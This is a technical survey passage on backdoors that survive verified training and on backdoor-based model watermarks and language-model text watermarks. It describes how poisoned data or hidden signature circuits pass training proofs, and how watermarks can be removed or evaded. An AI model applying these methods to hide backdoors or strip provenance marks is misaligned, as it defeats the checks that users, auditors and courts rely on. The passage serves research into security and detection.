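A training proof with honest randomness would rule out the white-box backdoors in which the trainer tampers only with the first layer, but not backdoors that come from poisoned data. If Snoogle adds doctored loan records to the data before committing to it, honest training on those records can produce a backdoor, and the proof will still be valid. Alam and Saalmann explain that secure computation can't prevent this, because it holds participants to the protocol but lets them choose their own inputs.

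Signatures can limit the choice of data. Garg, Goel and colleagues suggest that a trainer who builds on features computed by someone else's model could prove that she holds valid signatures on those features. A credit agency could presumably also sign its records, so that Snoogle could not invent any. The bank would still have to trust the agency to sign only accurate records.

The learning algorithm C is another input. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that verified training works only when the provider supplies nothing but computing power. If the bank also relies on Snoogle's expertise, Snoogle writes the specification and could include a signature-checking circuit in the network. The proof would still pass, because Snoogle would have followed the specification. A bank that read the specification might notice the circuit, but the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues keeps the specification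 private to protect the trainer's methods, and the auditor sees only its hash.

Fine-tuning proofs also take the starting weights as given. LoRA leaves those weights unchanged, so a signature verifier hidden among them survives every proven step unless the added matrices happen to interfere with it. The client would also need a proof of the original training run, and nobody has yet produced one for a model of that size.

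## Watermarks and ownership proofs built from secret keys

A trainer can also plant hidden behaviour for a legitimate purpose. Suppose Snoogle sells the bank an honestly trained loan model and later suspects that a competitor is running a stolen copy. To prove this, Snoogle needs a watermark, a mark that it can demonstrate later and that a thief can't easily remove. A signature on the weight files won't help, because the thief can change a few weights and leave out the signature.

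### A trigger set in sealed envelopes

*Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) uses a backdoor as the watermark. The owner collects 100 abstract images, gives each a random label such as "automobile", and trains the network on them along with the ordinary data. Marked networks gave the assigned label for all 100 images. An unmarked CIFAR-10 network did so for 7, close to the 10 expected by chance with ten classes.

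This doesn't yet prove ownership, because a thief could run the model on 100 odd pictures, record its answers and present them as his own trigger set. The owner therefore publishes a commitment to each image and label in advance, for example on a blockchain, which fixes the date. In a dispute, she opens the commitments before a judge, who checks that the labels are wrong for the images and that the model outputs nearly all of those labels.

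The proof that nobody can claim a stranger's model this way assumes that images chosen in advance rarely fool a newly trained network. But adversarial examples made for one network often fool others. An impostor could commit to images that fool her own network, then wait for someone else's network to make the same mistakes. A judge could reduce this risk by requiring randomly generated images and labels.

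Opening the commitments also exposes the trigger set, and anyone who has seen it can remove the watermark by training the model further. The owner can embed several trigger sets and reveal one per dispute, but a network can hold only a limited number. Adi and colleagues also outline a reusable version of the proof. The owner commits to extra images, and the verifier picks about half of them at random for her to open. If 20 of her commitments were invalid, the chance that none of them would be opened is about one in a million. She then proves in zero knowledge that the model assigns the committed labels to the unopened images. Adi and colleagues left open the problem of making such a proof efficient enough for practical use.

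Adi and colleagues prove that a thief can't remove the mark if the backdoor is "strong", meaning that anyone who could remove it quickly could also train an accurate model from any starting point just as quickly. Their experiments give some support to this. When they fine-tuned marked networks with as much data and as many passes as the original training, marks present from the start survived almost intact, but marks added to a finished network were weaker. When they planted a second trigger set in a marked network and fine-tuned it, the original set survived better than the new one, which could help a judge decide who marked the network first.

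Retraining an ImageNet network for CIFAR-10 weakened the mark. With its original output layer restored, the network gave the chosen label for only 24 of the 100 images. That fails the formal test but is still strong evidence. If the labels were random and fixed in advance, an unrelated network with 1,000 classes would match that many labels with a probability below 1 in 10^49. However, an owner can restore the output layer only if she has the thief's weights.

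*Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* appeared in February 2018, and *Have You Stolen My Model?*, on evasion attacks, followed in September. In an evasion attack, the thief leaves the mark in place and tries to make the owner's test fail, for instance by refusing to classify abstract images. *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) and *Removing Backdoor-Based Watermarks in Neural Networks with Limited Data* (2020) both cite Fine-Pruning, a defence against malicious backdoors. A thief can use such defences against watermarks, because a method that removes backdoors works regardless of why someone planted them.

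### An ownership proof that needs two queries

The backdoor that Bogdanov and colleagues hide in a random first layer can also serve as a proof of ownership. The trainer knows a vector z of +1s and −1s that the first layer maps almost to zero. To prove that she made the model, she reveals z. The verifier queries the model on the all-zero input and on z, and accepts if the two outputs are close enough.

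In the earlier example with four inputs, the row (0.43, 0.17, 0.97, 0.73) turns z = (1, −1, −1, 1) into 0.02, while (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 2.30. With four inputs, anyone could find z by trying all 16 sign vectors. At realistic sizes, the theorem guarantees that

- the mark is as hard to detect as the backdoor
- the verifier always accepts the trainer's proof
- no efficient outsider can produce an acceptable proof, even with all the weights, except with negligible probability.

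The theorem relies on the same lattice assumption and the same constraints on the network as the backdoor does.

Revealing z proves ownership only once, because anyone who has seen it can present it as his own. To prove ownership repeatedly, the trainer can instead prove in zero knowledge that she knows a suitable z. Someone who has collected all her earlier proofs can't make a new one, but he could replay an old one, so a careful verifier would ask for a proof that includes a fresh random number. Bogdanov and colleagues expect these proofs to be practical because the verifier's check is simple. If the weights are public, the trainer could presumably reduce the computation further by proving only that Az is small, without running the later layers.

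The query test needs the model's numerical output. A thief could put a classifier on top of the model and return only a label, and matching labels for two inputs are very weak evidence. The thief could also recognise the all-zero query, but the owner can avoid this by submitting an ordinary input x together with x + z.

Retraining the later layers should leave the mark in place as long as they don't stretch distances much more than before. Changing the first layer is more damaging. With a million inputs, adding random noise of size 0.001 to every weight in A changes each entry of Az by about 0.001 × √1,000,000 = 1. Anyone can produce a change of that size by altering a single input coordinate by one, so the closeness of the two outputs no longer proves anything. The same noise changes the first layer's response to ordinary inputs by only about 0.1 per cent. Bogdanov and colleagues mention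 an alternative measure, the change in output divided by the change in input, which would tolerate more noise because z changes every coordinate.

### Signatures for owners and customers

Ngo and colleagues also used their signature verifier for defence, to watermark models. The owner signs 100 pictures of handwritten digits and assigns each one a label computed from the picture and her secret key. The verifier makes the model give that label only when the picture comes with a valid signature.

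For authentication, the classifier gives real answers to customers with a valid key and scrambled answers to everyone else. To trace leaks, the owner gives each of 100 customers a copy that assigns different labels to the same trigger pictures. The table shows the percentage of pictures for which the model gave the intended answer.

| Use | CIFAR-10, right key | CIFAR-10, wrong key | ImageNet, right key | ImageNet, wrong key |
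|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark (trigger pictures) | 100 | 14 | 100 | 0 |
| Authentication (test pictures) | 92.26 | 9.91 | 80.11 | 0.09 |
| Tracing (own labels against another customer's) | 100 | 10.04 | 100 | 0.10 |

In the tracing test on CIFAR-10, the best match between one customer's copy and another customer's labels was 23 per cent. With ten classes and 9,900 such pairs, chance alone should produce about one match that good.

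The proofs assume that a thief can only query the model, but the thief Ngo and colleagues describe obtains the model itself through malware or an insider. Someone who has the files can delete the verifier or make it accept everyone. The authentication scheme also has customers send their secret signing keys to the service, where a break-in could expose them. Normally, customers would sign on their own computers and send only the signatures.

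### Sampling text with a key

A provider may want to mark a model's output instead of the model. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible token, and a sampling program randomly draws one according to these probabilities. The provider can hide a mark in the random numbers used for the draw.

Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2024), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, require that no efficient tester without the secret key can distinguish marked text from ordinary output, even by choosing each prompt after seeing the earlier replies. This applies the black-box undetectability of model backdoors to text. Undetectability also guarantees quality, because any loss that users could notice would reveal the watermark. The construction needs only one-way functions, which are sufficient to build pseudorandom functions.

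Suppose the model assigns probability 0.7 to "large" and 0.3 to "big" as the next word. An ordinary sampler draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and writes "large" if u is below 0.7 and "big" otherwise. A keyed sampler uses the same rule but computes u from the secret key and the position in the text. If u is 0.12, 0.64 and 0.91 at three such positions, the model writes "large", "large" and "big".

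The detector has the key but not the prompt, so it can't compute the word probabilities. It recomputes u and guesses "large" when u is below 0.5 and "big" otherwise. This guess is wrong only when u lies between 0.5 and 0.7, so it is right 80 per cent of the time. For text written without the key, it is right half the time. Over 200 such choices, the detector should be right about 160 times on marked text and 100 times on unmarked text, a gap of more than eight standard deviations. When the model assigns all the probability to one word, the choice carries no information about u, so a short factual answer may be impossible to mark.

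*Let Watermarks Speak* (2024) proves undetectability for a scheme of this type by comparing a sampler that uses pseudorandom numbers with one that uses truly random numbers. Anyone who could tell their texts apart could also tell the numbers apart. But the pseudorandom numbers must never repeat. If u depended only on the position, a tester could detect the watermark by asking the same question twice and getting the same reply. A sampler can avoid this by generating an opening passage with ordinary randomness and feeding that passage into the pseudorandom function.

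### A mark that anyone can check

If detecting a watermark requires a secret key, only the provider and those it trusts with the key can check for it. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) describes two cases where this is a problem. A patient may not want to send a medical summary to the provider to learn whether a model wrote it. And if someone accuses the provider in court of generating harmful text, the court can't rely on the provider's own test. The provider can't solve this by publishing the key, because anyone could then put the watermark on any text.

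Fairoze and colleagues hide a digital signature in the text instead:

1. The model writes a block of text normally, and the provider computes two hashes of it.
2. The provider signs one hash, adds an error-correcting code to the signature, and uses the other hash to make the result look random.
3. For each bit of the result, the model writes another block, redrawing it until the block's hash equals that bit.

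Each block takes about two attempts on average. Anyone with the public key can hash the blocks to recover the bits and then check the signature. Without the public key, no efficient tester can distinguish the text from ordinary output, provided the model could have written each block in enough different ways. The error-correcting code makes up for a limited number of predictable blocks.

Embedding the 512-bit signature at one bit per 16-token block takes 8,192 tokens, which is far more than most replies contain, and the error-correcting code makes it longer still.

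The guarantee against forgery is that any text passing the test must share a long run of tokens with genuine output, but it doesn't cover the rest of the document. If someone pasted a genuine passage into an article and added a libellous paragraph, the detector would still report the provider's watermark.

### Marks that survive editing

| Scheme | Quality | Who can check | What a forger can't do | After changes |
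|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi and colleagues | Accuracy within 0.4 points in experiments | A judge who sees the trigger set | Open the owner's commitments | Survived most fine-tuning; the theorem assumes persistence |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Nearly the same distribution of models | Anyone, once the trainer supplies a proof | Produce a proof, even with the weights | Noise in the first layer can defeat the test |
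| Ngo and colleagues | Classifier unchanged | An auditor with the signatures | Forge a signature | Lasts only as long as the verifier |
| Christ and colleagues | No efficient tester without the key sees a difference | Holders of the secret key | Mark text without the key | Undetectability guarantees nothing |
| Fairoze and colleagues | No efficient tester without the public key sees a difference | Anyone with the public key | Mark text that contains no long genuine passage | Survives if a long enough passage stays intact |

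The undetectable watermarks rely on the same indistinguishability argument as malicious backdoors, but they must also survive attempts to remove them. Snoogle's backdoor succeeds if the bank sees no reason to act, but a thief who expects a watermark will try to remove it even if he can't detect one. Indistinguishability keeps him from learning whether the model has a watermark, but it doesn't prevent removal. Distillation, for example, removes a separate signature verifier whether or not the thief knows it is there.

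The same is true of text. If an editor replaces half the words in the "large" and "big" example, the detector is still right about 65 per cent of the time. Over 200 words that is 130 correct, about four standard deviations above chance. But if the editor deletes one word near the beginning, every later word shifts position, so the detector compares it with the wrong number and is right only about 50 per cent of the time.

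Robustness therefore needs its own construction, such as the pseudorandom error-correcting codes that Christ and Gunn introduced in 2024. Their codewords look random without the key, but the key holder can recognise them even after errors. In *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024) use such a code to choose an image generator's random starting point. They report that the marks were robust and preserved image quality in tests with Stable Diffusion 2.1. For text, Golowich and Moitra (2024) aimed for an undetectable mark that survives if an attacker inserts, replaces or deletes a fixed share of the text.

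*Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) bases an undetectable watermark on the difficulty of learning a parity of a few secret bits from noisy examples. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) examines a conflict between robustness and protection against forgery. The more editing a watermark survives, the more an attacker can change a genuine text without losing the provider's mark. Even a small edit, such as changing "safe" to "unsafe", can reverse the text's meaning.

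Fairoze and colleagues cite a 2024 result that a watermark can't, in general, survive all changes that preserve a text's meaning. Intuitively, an editor who can recognise equally good wording can keep replacing sentences until almost nothing of the original remains. A public detector makes this easier because the editor can run it after each change and stop when the watermark disappears, but if detection requires a secret key, the editor has to guess when to stop.

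A watermark added during sampling also requires the provider to run the sampler. Someone who downloads an open model can sample with ordinary random numbers instead and produce unmarked text. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024) addresses this case, in which the watermark has to be in the model's weights.
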